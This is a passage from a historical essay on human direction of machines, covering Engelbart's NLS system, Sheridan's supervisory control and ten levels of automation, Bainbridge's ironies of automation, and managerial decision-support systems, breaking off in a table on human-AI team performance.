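Directing machines in this way takes skill. Engelbart made training part of the system from the start, and in *Design considerations for knowledge workshop terminals* (1973) he still assumed that most users would absorb a great deal of it.

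Engelbart's program needed a person because he wanted that person to understand the problem, and a computer can't do that for them. An architect who receives a finished design may have an excellent building, but he has not learned what the site allows or why the windows face east. This reason differs from needing a person because the machine lacks ability or information, or because people refuse to hand over a decision.

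The less the user wants to understand, the weaker this reason is. Engelbart also promised faster and better solutions, and a client who only wants a building doesn't need to sit at the screen. His classification of processes doesn't reserve executive work for people either. If a machine could plan, select and supervise by itself, the whole job would become one large explicit-artifact process.

### What NLS delivered in 1968

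Engelbart's group at SRI, the Augmentation Research Center, spent the following years building the oNLine System, or NLS. Its members used their own tools every day and improved them as they went, a method Engelbart called bootstrapping. According to *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002), the group presented NLS at a computer conference on December 9, 1968, as a single place to write, edit, run programs and schedule work. Engelbart and English reported in *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (1968) that one time-shared computer served twelve display workstations at once.

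Users pointed with one hand, using the mouse, which the group had invented. With the other hand, they pressed combinations of keys on a five-key keyset, like chords on a piano. The 31 possible combinations were enough for the alphabet, so a practiced user could enter short commands without reaching for the ordinary keyboard. To move a word, for example, the user gave the command, pointed twice and confirmed. According to *NLS/Augment*, some of the staff became so fluent that they signaled chords to each other across the room with their fingers.

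At a 1995 symposium, the computer scientist Alan Kay described skilled NLS users as "flying along" at several commands a second. Kay knew NLS from his time at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), and his remarks are recorded in Memex and Beyond's *Notes from the Panels*.

NLS also changed how people organized their writing. Users arranged documents as outlines, whose branches they could hide or rearrange. Engelbart told the Smithsonian Institution about an excellent programmer who said he did not think in outlines and that nobody would make him start. The programmer became a convert once he tried writing programs that way. From about 1970 the group also kept a Journal, a permanent archive of linked messages and documents that grew to more than 30,000 entries in five years.

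These are favorable reports from Engelbart and an admirer, and they do not measure how much more a trained user accomplished. Bootstrapping also meant that the system's first users were its builders, who had strong reasons to learn it. Their success therefore revealed little about how other people would manage.

### Why most people chose something easier

In 1967 Engelbart volunteered to run the Arpanet's information center, expecting that people who came for documents would stay to use NLS. Bardini and Friedewald found that the other laboratories mostly wanted a library. Simple email programs met their needs, and the NLS mail and Journal features never spread beyond Engelbart's group. The Advanced Research Projects Agency stopped funding the group in 1974, and SRI sold the project to the time-sharing company Tymshare in 1977.

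Many of Engelbart's staff had left for PARC by then, and researchers there redesigned his system around "user-friendliness". They kept the mouse but eventually paired it with an ordinary keyboard. Kay said PARC had made its overlapping windows as naive as possible because they were meant for children, who would later move on to something like NLS. Companies then sold the children's version to adults, adopting several of Engelbart's artifacts but leaving out most of the methods and training he had considered part of the same system.

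In *Tricycles vs. Training Wheels*, Lloyd (2006) admired NLS but made the usual criticism that it was hard to learn, with "a learning wall rather than a learning curve". Users had to learn a new way to communicate and, if they wanted the keyset, a new way to type. He thought the rewards were great but took "heroic dedication" to reach. Engelbart recalled that other researchers had called the system too complex, though they praised the mouse, and that people rejected the keyset without considering it.

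NLS faced other obstacles besides training. The group had to build its own display for $80,000, according to TidBITS's *Douglas Engelbart*. Bardini and Friedewald also describe bitter conflicts within the laboratory, which was trying to provide a reliable service while constantly changing the system for research. The failure of NLS is therefore weaker evidence against skilled direction than it looks.

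Engelbart answered the criticism that his system was hard to learn by comparing tricycles with bicycles. A tricycle is easier and more natural to ride, but almost everyone over five prefers a bicycle because it is worth the trouble of learning. He thought the computer industry treated ease of learning as its highest goal and was still automating what people already did. At the 1995 symposium, he said that even 200 hours of specialized training would be less than boot camp.

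Whether 200 hours of training is too much depends on how someone spends the week. A programmer who saved four hours a week with NLS would recover the training time in 50 weeks. A sales manager who halved the two hours a week he spent writing reports would need almost four years. Engelbart's argument is convincing for people who work with text all day, but most computer buyers had other jobs. Unlike a child who has seen other children ride bicycles, they also had to put in the time before they could know what they would gain from it.

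Kay also objected that easy systems are like a bicycle with training wheels "that nobody knows they are on", so nobody tries to take them off. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *How Doug Engelbart taught kids to ride a bike (without training wheels)* adds that training wheels can impede learning, because a child never learns to steer on a bicycle that cannot tilt. By this argument, people who start with an easy system may never learn to use a better one. But 99% Invisible suggests that without simple products most people might have been too intimidated to start.

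Engelbart accepted that nobody could retrain a whole organization at once, so he proposed small, highly trained teams that would support their colleagues and show them what was possible. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, answered on the same panel that each step had to be "down-hill for the person who has to make that step". NLS had offered its users linked documents in 1968, but most people first used them on the Web, where following a link took one click and no training.

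## Supervisory control of remote machines

The architect in Engelbart's example saw each change on his screen immediately, so he could give the clerk one small request after another. From the 1960s, Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, and his colleagues studied machines that people could not direct this way. They had in mind machines on the moon or the sea floor, where signals take seconds to arrive or the picture is too poor to steer by.

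Brooks and Sheridan (1979), in *Superman*, recalled an early success of remotely controlled machines. In 1966 a lost hydrogen bomb lay on a steep undersea slope off the coast of Spain. The crewed submersible Alvin became entangled while marking the bomb, and its crew kept it at a distance afterwards. A remotely controlled vehicle then attached the lines and raised the bomb. Human divers still worked about four times as fast as remote vehicles, but they often died doing so and could not work in deep water.

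### Four seconds for every movement

A cable carries commands to an undersea vehicle almost instantly, but a long cable is heavy and drags in the water. Brooks and Sheridan considered using sound instead. Sound travels through water at about 1,600 meters a second, so at a depth of 1,600 meters, a command takes one second to reach the vehicle and the first part of a picture takes another second to return. A sound channel also carries so little information that the rest of even a coarse picture takes about two more seconds to arrive. The operator waits about four seconds to see the result of each movement.

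If removing a nut takes 30 small movements, and the operator waits four seconds to check each one before ordering the next, the waiting alone takes 120 seconds. The operator could instead send the subgoal "remove this nut" to a computer on the vehicle that can sense the nut by touch and choose the movements itself, which would cut the total wait to four seconds.

The computer on the vehicle can also react immediately if the nut slips. The operator would see the slip three seconds late, and a command to stop would take another second to arrive. Wiener worried about machines that act faster than people can criticize them. A long enough delay creates the same problem with a slow machine, because it can do damage before its operator can stop it.

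Brooks and Sheridan reported that delay had made remote handling take at least four times as long in earlier experiments. In 1967 William Ferrell and Sheridan proposed that the operator treat the remote computer as a supervisor treats a subordinate, telling it what to do and leaving it to work out the details.

### What the supervisor does

In *supervisory control*, a person instructs and monitors a machine from time to time, and the machine acts alone in between. Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984) adds the stricter condition that the computer must use its own sensors to adjust what it does. A computer that only translates the operator's commands into detailed movements, without checking their effect, is under supervisory control only in the looser sense.

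Sheridan and Hennessy gave the supervisor five tasks. For an undersea repair they might look like this:

- *Plan*: decide which nut to remove and in what order to do the work.
- *Instruct*: give the computer a program for removing it.
- *Monitor*: watch the work and make small adjustments.
- *Intervene*: stop the program or take over if something goes wrong.
- *Learn*: use the experience to plan the next repair better.

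A supervisor may adjust the work every few seconds, intervene occasionally and revise the plan only after the job is finished. Someone who only monitors has much less influence over the result than someone who also plans. Drexler later drew this distinction by separating participation, guidance and monitoring.

In this scheme the operator sets subgoals for a task whose overall goal has already been set. For example, an oil company decides to have a wellhead repaired, and the operator decides that a certain nut has to come off. Sheridan and Hennessy held that such systems "can never be completely closed", because a person must be able to set new subgoals.

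People were thought to handle unusual situations better than any automatic controller because engineers could not write equations for such situations or put numbers on the criteria for a good result. In nuclear power plants, for example, automatic systems responded to extreme faults, but operators had to take the follow-up actions and deal with most lesser faults. Automatic controllers therefore lacked usable criteria as well as ability, and faster computers would not supply those criteria.

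### Ten levels of automation

A teleoperator is a machine that a person operates from a distance. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a ten-level scale of how much freedom a supervisor can leave a machine.

| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the job once the person hands it over | Every decision |
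| 2 | Helps by working out the options | Choosing among them |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one | Choosing, with or without the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Deciding whether to carry it out |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in time for the person to stop it | Stopping it |
| 7 | Does the whole job, then reports what it did | Reading the report |
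| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report | Reading a report, if there is one |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | Nothing that the computer must wait for |

At level 4, the computer takes over selecting the action, but the person can still refuse it. The person loses the ability to refuse at level 7. If nobody is paying attention, for example because the operator has left the room, the action does not happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

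A sales manager who approves each of forty steps is working at level 5, and one who comes back for the finished report is at level 7. Both managers decided that there should be a report. The computer takes over that decision only at level 10, so the scale deals with judgment and execution until its last level, where it also covers the choice of purpose.

### How SUPERMAN took off a nut

Thurston Brooks, a master's student of Sheridan's at MIT, built a system called SUPERMAN to try out supervisory control. It consisted of a mechanical arm, a computer and a console with buttons for common commands. The operator taught it a job by moving the arm through the job once and pressing buttons along the way. For removing a nut, the program went as follows:

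1. The operator places the arm's hand on the nut and records that position.
2. The operator enters a command to grip and sets the force of the grip.
3. The operator turns the hand by half a turn and records the new position.
4. The operator enters a short pull away from the bolt.
5. The operator enters a test. If the resistance to the pull is above a set level, the nut is still on the bolt.
6. If it is still on, the hand moves back, lets go and repeats the job from step 1. If it is free, the hand keeps hold of it and the program ends.

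The operator demonstrates one half turn, and the force test determines how many half turns the nut needs. The computer stores the positions relative to the first one, so the same program works on a nut at any place or angle. The operator only has to put the hand on the new nut and press a button. Brooks and Sheridan thought that recognizing objects in pictures would be too unreliable for this work for many years, so they relied on a person to locate the nut.

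A second program dropped the nut in a box. The box was always in the same place relative to the arm, so the computer could find it without help. With the two programs joined, the operator could remove the nut and put it away by pressing one button. The arm then returned to where the operator had left it, and the operator had control again.

Control could also return to the operator earlier. If the arm hit something, it backed away, sounded an alarm and waited for instructions. The operator could also take over by pressing a stop button or pulling on the controls. The handover was complicated because one of the controls was a *master arm*, whose movements the remote arm copied. By the time the operator took over, the remote arm had moved and the master arm had not, so the computer had to remove the mismatch gradually while the operator was steering.

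In a small trial, two operators watched the arm follow a random path and had to take control when it entered a danger area. They strayed farthest from the best path just after taking over and at a sharp corner. Using a joystick, one strayed by as much as 3.5 inches and the other by 7.2. Brooks and Sheridan attributed these errors partly to reaction time, although both operators expected to take over.

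SUPERMAN's tests show how much depends on turning a criterion into something a machine can measure. Its program for opening a valve turned the valve until it resisted, then displayed "VALVE OPEN". A valve that jammed halfway would presumably also resist and produce the same message. The program for putting on a bolt could distinguish a tight bolt from a crossed thread and from a thread that had failed to catch, but, as in batch computing, someone had to think of those failures beforehand.

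SUPERMAN also shows that one machine can operate at several levels of automation at once. The operator alone decided whether to remove a nut (level 1), while the computer decided whether the nut needed another half turn and went ahead without asking (closer to level 7).

### Supervised and manual control compared

In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan compared SUPERMAN with four kinds of manual control: a joystick, a set of switches, and the master arm with and without *force feedback*, which lets the operator feel what the remote arm touches. The operators worked from television pictures, with one or two camera views. Brooks, who was one of the operators, had over 200 hours of practice, four others had about 20 hours each, and two had only three.

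Supervised control was faster than the joystick and the switches in nearly every case, but the master arm was harder to beat:

| Task | Manual control that was faster than supervised control |
|---|---|
| Fetching a tool | Master arm with force feedback |
| Returning a tool | Master arm with force feedback |
| Removing a nut | Master arm with force feedback |
| Sorting 13 samples into two buckets | Master arm, with or without force feedback |
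| Opening or closing a valve | None with one camera view; the simpler controls with two |
| Digging | Master arm, with or without force feedback |

Supervised operators also generally made fewer errors, such as hitting things with the arm. Their one new kind of error was pressing the wrong button, which sent a sample to the wrong bucket. The gains were largest for fetching and returning tools, where the operator only had to press a button. People with little training gained more than those with a lot.

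Brooks and Sheridan saw no reason in principle why the master arm should outperform computer control, since a computer could copy a person's best movements. In practice, people adapted their movements as they went, while the computer followed more rigid paths and spent time on calculations.

The comparison was unfair to supervised control because it was run with no delay and a good picture, although delay and poor pictures were the reasons for proposing supervision. Brooks and Sheridan had intended to test both but did not have them ready in time. The comparison also favored supervised control in one respect, because the times left out the work of teaching the computer each program. That work matters little when the same program is used to remove a hundred nuts, but it may cancel the gain for a job that someone does once.

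The evidence is also thin. At most three people did each task, and only one did the digging and valve tasks. For the nut and valve tasks, Brooks and Sheridan calculated the supervised times by adding the fixed time the program needed to the time a person took to position the hand. The results support supervisory control for routine jobs but provide little evidence about unusual ones.

Afterwards, Brooks and Sheridan noticed that people had complained of fatigue and boredom when they steered by hand, but not when they supervised. The researchers had not set out to measure this, and the supervised work still gave people something to do every few seconds.

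How well operators use such a machine depends on how much they trust it. Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out that an operator who distrusts a reliable machine will waste time checking it or do the job by hand. Operators can also trust a machine too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cited a 1982 study in which relative novices sometimes gave a task to a computer even though they could have done it better and faster themselves.

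Sheridan and his colleagues thought fully autonomous robots were out of reach for the time being, so people should keep at least the planning and the higher decisions. In the longer term, they expected computers to replace some human functions and make greater demands on others, so people would need better ways of working with computers.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Sheridan had summarized the policy behind supervisory control as automating "what we understand and can predict" and hoping that the supervisor would take care of the rest. Licklider had likewise left very rare situations to people. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, of University College London, examined how this policy affects the people involved, mainly in chemical plants, power stations and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft.

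Designers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable. They automate the parts they know how to, which are usually the easy ones, and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

Taking over from an automatic system requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After years of watching the system run, the experienced operator may have become a beginner again. Taking over is also harder because something has usually gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling.

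Knowledge also fades, and people acquire it by controlling the plant and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never learn the job by hand.

An operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing recently. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to take over in a hurry does not have time to do this.

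Monitoring is no easier. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people can keep watching a display that rarely changes for only about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring the operator to write down the readings does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge's most serious objection to monitoring is that it gives even a perfectly attentive operator "an impossible task". If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, the person cannot check them as they are made and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough for these decisions, it is unclear why the operator's opinion of them should count.

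Fitts's group had warned about standby operators, and Bainbridge added that the problem gets worse as automation improves. Operators stay in practice when a system fails every day but not when it fails every five years, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's research, with no experiment of its own. It applies only where people are expected to step in. She thought people would always have this role to some extent, for two reasons that do not depend on their being better than machines at the work. Automating every part of a process can cost more than it is worth, and the public would not accept dangerous systems with nobody in charge.

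### Better designs and more practice

Most of the remedies Bainbridge proposed either reduce the need for a sudden takeover or prepare people for one. She argued that a plant should shut down automatically if it can do so cheaply. The response must also be automatic when a failure develops within seconds, and if engineers cannot make that response reliable and a failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

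Automatic systems should fail in ways that operators can easily notice. A controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can mask the fault until it can no longer be controlled. If a person has to follow a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed that the person can follow, even if that means giving up some of the performance that automation was supposed to bring.

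Bainbridge suggested training operators by having them control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that is impossible. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so operators should learn general problem-solving strategies as well as fixed responses. She found it odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions do not cover a situation.

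Computer assistance that leaves operators in control avoids some of these problems, but not reliably. Bainbridge cited an experiment in which people did worse with a computer's advice because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's. In another, pilots flew better with an autopilot when the cockpit was busy, but better by hand when they had only one thing to control. Assistance seems most useful when people have too much to do, as long as they know which tasks the computer has taken on.

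Later writers have mostly found that the problems persist. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and concluded that faster and more reliable machines had not removed the problems. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extended the argument to the remedies, saying that training, procedures and better design can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve. *AI and the ironies of automation* applied the original argument to office workers who monitor AI agents. These reviews and commentaries show that the argument still seems relevant, but they do not measure how much skill people lose.

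*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centers introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these examinations before the system was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards.

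The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. It also tested only whether skills fade, not whether people can monitor a machine or take over from it in an emergency. But Bainbridge had expected skills to fade in people who mostly watched, while these doctors had used the system for only a few months and had kept handling the instrument and examining every patient themselves.

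## Decision-support systems for managers

Sheridan described engineers as automating what they understood and leaving the rest to a supervisor. In business, the rest included most of a manager's work. By 1970 computers had been running payrolls and keeping stock records for years, but Gorry and Scott Morton (1971), both at MIT, complained in *A Framework for Management Information Systems* that few of these systems had changed how managers made decisions. They wanted companies to build what became known as a *decision-support system*, an interactive computer system that helps a person make decisions that are not fully structured.

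### Simon's two kinds of decision

Gorry and Scott Morton combined two older classifications. One came from Herbert Simon, an American social scientist and a founder of AI research. In *The New Science of Management Decision*, published the same year as Licklider's paper, Simon called a decision *programmed* to the extent that it is repetitive and someone has worked out a definite procedure for it. A *nonprogrammed* decision is new, hard to pin down, or so important that it "deserves a custom-tailored treatment", and whoever makes it has to fall back on general intelligence. Most decisions lie between the two. Gorry and Scott Morton renamed the two types *structured* and *unstructured* because they wanted words that referred to the problem and not to the computer.

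Simon's definition contains two reasons for giving a decision to a person. Either nobody has found a procedure for it, or it is so important that a company's directors want to make it themselves even if a good procedure exists.

Simon also divided each decision into three phases. In the *intelligence* phase, a term he borrowed from the military, a person looks for conditions that call for a decision. In the *design* phase, the person invents and analyzes possible courses of action, and in the *choice* phase selects one. A sales manager might notice that the northern branch is losing customers, work out how to close it or replace its head, and choose between the two. The phases are nested, like Engelbart's processes. Working out how to close a branch raises smaller problems, each of which goes through the same three phases.

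A decision is fully structured only if there is a rule for every phase. Gorry and Scott Morton called a decision semi-structured if one or two phases lack a rule, and they thought interactive computers could help most with these decisions. In their example, a problem is hard to find but easy to solve once found. A person and a computer could search for the problem together, and the computer could then design and choose the solution alone. This is the reverse of the usual arrangement, in which the machine prepares the options and the person makes the final choice.

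### A table of management decisions

The other classification came from Robert Anthony of Harvard Business School, who sorted management activities by what they are for. *Strategic planning* sets an organization's objectives, along with the resources and policies for reaching them. *Management control* makes sure that people use those resources well. *Operational control* makes sure that specific tasks get done. Gorry and Scott Morton crossed Anthony's activities with Simon's kinds of decision:

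| Activity | Largely structured | Largely unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control | When to reorder a common part, and how many | Which jobs to run on which machines |
| Management control | Comparing engineered costs with the budget | Setting next year's budget |
| Strategic planning | How an oil company should divide its transport between large tankers, small tankers and pipelines | Whether to buy another company, when, and at what price |

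A decision's place in the hierarchy does not determine how structured it is. The oil company's fleet may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but Gorry and Scott Morton expected a simulation to settle most of the decision. Scheduling a workshop is everyday work, but they knew of no good model for it.

The table nearly separates purposes from judgment. Anthony's categories show where an organization chooses its objectives, and Simon's show how much judgment a decision takes. But both structured decisions that Gorry and Scott Morton listed under strategic planning, the tanker fleet and the location of a factory, are about means. A company can use economics to choose between tankers and pipelines once it has decided to move oil as cheaply as possible. Gorry and Scott Morton gave no example of a structured decision about what a company's objectives should be, and the table doesn't reveal this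 gap because Anthony had put objectives and the means of reaching them in one category.

Gorry and Scott Morton observed that almost all existing systems dealt with structured decisions in operational control, while senior managers spent their effort on strategic planning. Many companies planned to serve these managers later by adding up the detailed data they already collected for daily operations. Gorry and Scott Morton thought this was a mistake, because strategic planners need broad information, much of it from outside the company, and it need not be very accurate. To forecast sales for the next five years, a company would do better to take a sample than to total every entry in its accounts.

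They also doubted that managers lacked information. Ackoff, an operations researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, had made the same complaint more forcefully in *Management Misinformation Systems* (1967). He had seen a daily stock report of about 600 pages circulate among managers. He didn't think designers could solve the problem by asking managers what they wanted to know, because people who don't understand what they control ask for everything to be safe. When an oil company's researchers asked its marketing managers what determines sales at a new service station, the managers named almost seventy variables. The researchers added about half as many again and built a forecast from the 35 or so that were statistically significant. Another team then made better predictions using only the flow of traffic.

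This fits poorly with the idea that people direct and machines execute. Those managers had a clear goal, but a computer that followed their instructions about what to consider would have done worse than one that ignored most of those instructions.

### How many units to order

Gorry and Scott Morton's best example of a decision that had passed from managers to formulas was when to reorder stock and how much to buy. In many companies, a well-paid middle manager had once made this decision for each item, and doing it skillfully made a large difference to profits. By 1971, a formula did better on average than most people for standard items.

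The formula balances two costs. Each order costs money to place and receive, which favors a few large orders. Each unit in the warehouse ties up money and space, which favors many small ones. Suppose a company sells *D* units a year, pays *S* for each order whatever its size, and pays *H* to hold one unit for a year. If it orders *Q* units at a time, it places *D/Q* orders a year. Stock falls steadily from *Q* to zero between deliveries, so the company holds *Q*/2 units on average. Its yearly cost is

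(*D/Q*) × *S* + (*Q*/2) × *H*

The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives the *economic order quantity*:

*Q* = √(2*DS/H*)

With a demand of 1,200 units a year, $50 per order and $3 to hold a unit for a year, 2*DS/H* is 40,000, and the company should order 200 units at a time. Ordering half or twice as many costs 25 percent more:

| Units per order | Orders a year | Cost of ordering | Cost of holding | Total |
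|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | $600 | $150 | $750 |
| 200 | 6 | $300 | $300 | $600 |
| 400 | 3 | $150 | $600 | $750 |

A second rule determines when to order. If delivery takes two weeks, the company will sell about 46 units while it waits, so the computer places an order when stock falls to that level, the reorder point. Rules now cover all three of Simon's phases. The computer detects the problem when stock reaches the reorder point, calculates a solution and carries it out.

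The computer can take the demand from sales records, so the person supplies only the two costs and the aim of minimizing them. This is much less direction than the middle manager used to provide, but it still requires some judgment. The cost of holding a unit for a year doesn't appear on any invoice, because it depends on what else the company could do with the money and how likely the part is to become obsolete. If the true figure were $12 instead of $3, the right order would be 100 units instead of 200. The aim can also be wrong. A hospital that stocks an antidote cares much more about never running out, which the formula doesn't account for.

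The program can be wrong too. Ackoff described a division of a medium-sized company that had bought about $2 million worth of equipment to control its stock automatically. After a year, the division wanted to replace the equipment with a newer model at several times the price, and the company's chairman asked Ackoff whether it should. After a long briefing, Ackoff used old daily reports to plot the stock of one part by hand. He found that the computer had reordered the part when its stock was at the maximum level the system allowed. The designer said Ackoff had happened on one of the system's few errors. But the program had used the maximum level as the reorder point, and it did the same for more than half of the roughly thirty parts on Ackoff's list.

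By the end of the day, Ackoff had estimated that the new system cost almost $150,000 a month more than the manual one it had replaced, mostly in excess stock. Anyone could have checked this system's decisions with pencil and paper, although Bainbridge later doubted that people could check a computer's decisions. The managers had not asked the obvious questions because they did not feel competent to challenge a computer. Ackoff thought they would never have let a manual system get so far out of control. He concluded that no company should install such a system until it has trained its managers to evaluate it.

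### The line moves

Gorry and Scott Morton's framework separated structured from unstructured decisions, and they expected the boundary to keep moving. Once people understand a decision well enough to write down a procedure for it, they can give it to a computer, which frees the manager for other work. Fitts's group had taken a similar view of judgment.

Decision-support systems speed up the movement of decisions from managers to computers. To build one, an analyst has to draw out the manager's model of the business, which the manager has never put into words. The computer can then take over any part of the model that the two of them can state precisely. Gorry and Scott Morton said openly that this would continually move decisions from the unstructured category to the structured one. Building a system that leaves judgment to the manager is therefore also a way to study that judgment, and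 may lead to automating it.

Later scholars questioned whether a single line divides structured problems from unstructured ones. In *Decision Support Systems*, Ginzberg and Stohr (1982) reported the objection that a problem is structured or unstructured only for a particular person or group, since what puzzles a new manager may be routine for an experienced one. *An experimental validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton framework* reports critics' complaints that even widely accepted frameworks in the field lacked evidence and testable definitions.

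Organizations also move decisions from human judgment to fixed rules without understanding them any better. A bank can replace its loan officers' judgment with a rule so that every branch treats customers alike, even if the rule is cruder than a good officer's judgment. A decision can also return to people. The order formula works while demand is steady and deliveries arrive on time, but during a strike at the supplier someone has to decide what to order.

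### An endless supply of problems

Gorry and Scott Morton saw no threat to managers if computers kept taking over more decisions, because "we are dealing with an infinite set of problems". For every problem that people solve, they wrote, another ten are waiting. Simon had predicted in the 1960s that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but Gorry and Scott Morton gave no date.

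Suppose a company has ten managers, and a new system takes over decisions that filled 40 percent of their time. All ten will stay fully occupied only if the company finds another four managers' worth of problems. Even if the supply of problems is endless, solving them has to be worth a manager's salary. Reordering stock had a large effect on profits, but the next ten problems may have a small one. The managers also have to be able to solve them, and someone who has spent twenty years learning when to reorder bolts may not know how to handle a merger.

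The argument depends most heavily on the assumption that new problems need people. That was true in 1971, because someone had to understand a decision before anyone could program a computer to make it. With machine learning, it is no longer always true. If computers can take up new problems as soon as they appear, more problems will mean more work for computers rather than people.

Economists would go further and argue that even if computers did everything better than people, a company with limited computer time would save it for the tasks where the computers' lead was greatest and give the rest to people. This argument holds only while computer time is scarce. It also offers more protection for jobs than for pay, since no company would pay a manager more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work.

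A company has to decide which of its problems matter, and that depends on what it wants, regardless of what computers can do. A computer might forecast exactly how much money the company would save by closing a branch, but the forecast can't determine how much the company should care about the people who work there. Drexler likewise expected strategic choices to stay with people.

### Planning washing machines at Westinghouse

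Scott Morton had already tested an interactive system with managers doing real work. In the Laundry Equipment Division, one of about 70 divisions at Westinghouse Electric, a marketing manager and a production manager had to agree on sales, production and stock for each model and color in the coming months. In *The Impact of Interactive Visual Display Systems on the Management Planning Process* (1968), Scott Morton and Stephens, a Westinghouse employee, described what happened when these managers began planning at a screen.

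The managers could point at the screen with a light pen, so they needed no knowledge of computers. The system supplied past sales, production schedules, current stock and a first sales forecast. The data were at least a week old, which was recent enough for this kind of planning. The marketing manager added what he knew about competitors and estimated the effect of the division's promotions. The production manager added information about the state of the factory and the labor situation. They had to balance these factors at several levels at once, because plans that looked right for each model could add up to more machines than the factory could make.

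An answer took between one and ten seconds. Scott Morton and Stephens thought this speed changed the managers' way of working more than anything else did, and they described the effects using Simon's phases:

- *Intelligence*: the managers browsed through the data, followed up anything that looked odd and found more problems than before.
- *Design*: graphs made trends and deviations stand out, so the managers could see what their plans were based on.
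- *Choice*: the managers tried several solutions and saw the consequences of each, where they had previously argued about what the consequences would be.

The managers also began to want more data and more elaborate models. Like Licklider at his analog computer, they worked out what to ask next from the previous answer. The system supported the managers' judgment, but it also seemed to reduce the need for a staff member who analyzed the figures and mediated between the two departments.

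In *Management Decision Systems*, a later book on the trial, Scott Morton compared the managers' old and new ways of deciding, phase by phase. A before-and-after comparison can show that the managers worked differently, but some of the change may have come from their trying harder because a professor was watching. Scott Morton and Stephens also did not measure whether the new plans left fewer washing machines unsold. They did warn that putting an existing task on a terminal was unlikely to improve anyone's decisions unless somebody first analyzed the decision, a point enthusiasts often missed.

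Westinghouse's managers sat at the screen themselves, but many managers elsewhere did not. In *Decision Support Systems* (1979), Scott Morton thought it was often more sensible for a "chauffeur" to operate the system for the manager. By then there were about thirty detailed case studies of such systems. People rarely used the systems as the designers had intended, and many users said they didn't really use them to make decisions. They valued them for insight, flexibility and showing colleagues the logic of an analysis.

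### Portfolio managers who did not change

The Westinghouse system helped managers with decisions they were already making. Thomas Gerrity, another MIT scholar, had proposed a more ambitious method, in which the designer studies how managers decide, works out how they ought to decide, and builds a system to close the gap. The system first supports the managers' existing habits, then gradually leads them toward the better ones. For example, it might begin by helping an investment manager pick shares one at a time, and later encourage the manager to start from what each client's whole portfolio needs.

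Designers had used Gerrity's method to build a system for portfolio managers, who invest other people's money. For his doctoral thesis, *Individual differences in managerial decision making processes* (1974), which Scott Morton supervised, Charles Stabell studied how individual managers used the system. In *Design and Implementation of Decision Support Systems* (1975), he used the results to judge the method. Changing the managers' decisions as intended had proved difficult.

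Stabell gave three connected reasons. The method did not allow for the managers' limited capacity to change. The designers had not described the better way of deciding in terms anyone could act on. They had also kept control of the project, which made the managers more reluctant and turned the effort into manipulation. Stabell's remedy was to design such systems "with the manager, not for the manager".

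In Gerrity's method, the designers set the goal of changing how managers made decisions, and they used the computer to achieve it. The managers still made every investment decision, so a scale that records only who decides would show them in full control and leave out the designers' influence.

*An Investment Decision Making System* describes a system that did significantly change the jobs of its users, who were analysts and portfolio managers. A large institution had used it to manage pension funds for more than three years, praised it in its annual reports, and credited it with additional business. The owner's praise is weak evidence about the quality of the investments, but the case shows that managers can change how they work when their employer reorganizes the work around a system.

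Managers may also ignore a system that would help them. The Rotterdam School of Management reviewed sixteen studies of decision-support systems and found that companies were not using them to their full potential. People adopt a system if they think it improves their decisions, but they can overestimate or underestimate its benefit, like the operators Sheridan and Hennessy described.

### Are two better than one?

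Scott Morton argued in a 1979 paper that, for a large class of problems, a manager and an automated system together make better decisions than either can alone. Experiments can test this claim, but for years hardly anyone tried. Ginzberg and Stohr complained that scholars had fallen back on defining decision-support systems by their components or by how people build them, probably because the quality of a decision is so hard to measure. They proposed to define such a system by its use in situations where full automation is "not possible or not desirable". If a person adds nothing to the quality of a decision, the only remaining reason to use such a system is that full automation is not desirable.

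In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, all of MIT, published *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The loss was 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer from the 50th percentile to about the 41st.

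The average conceals large differences, as two of the experiments show:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |
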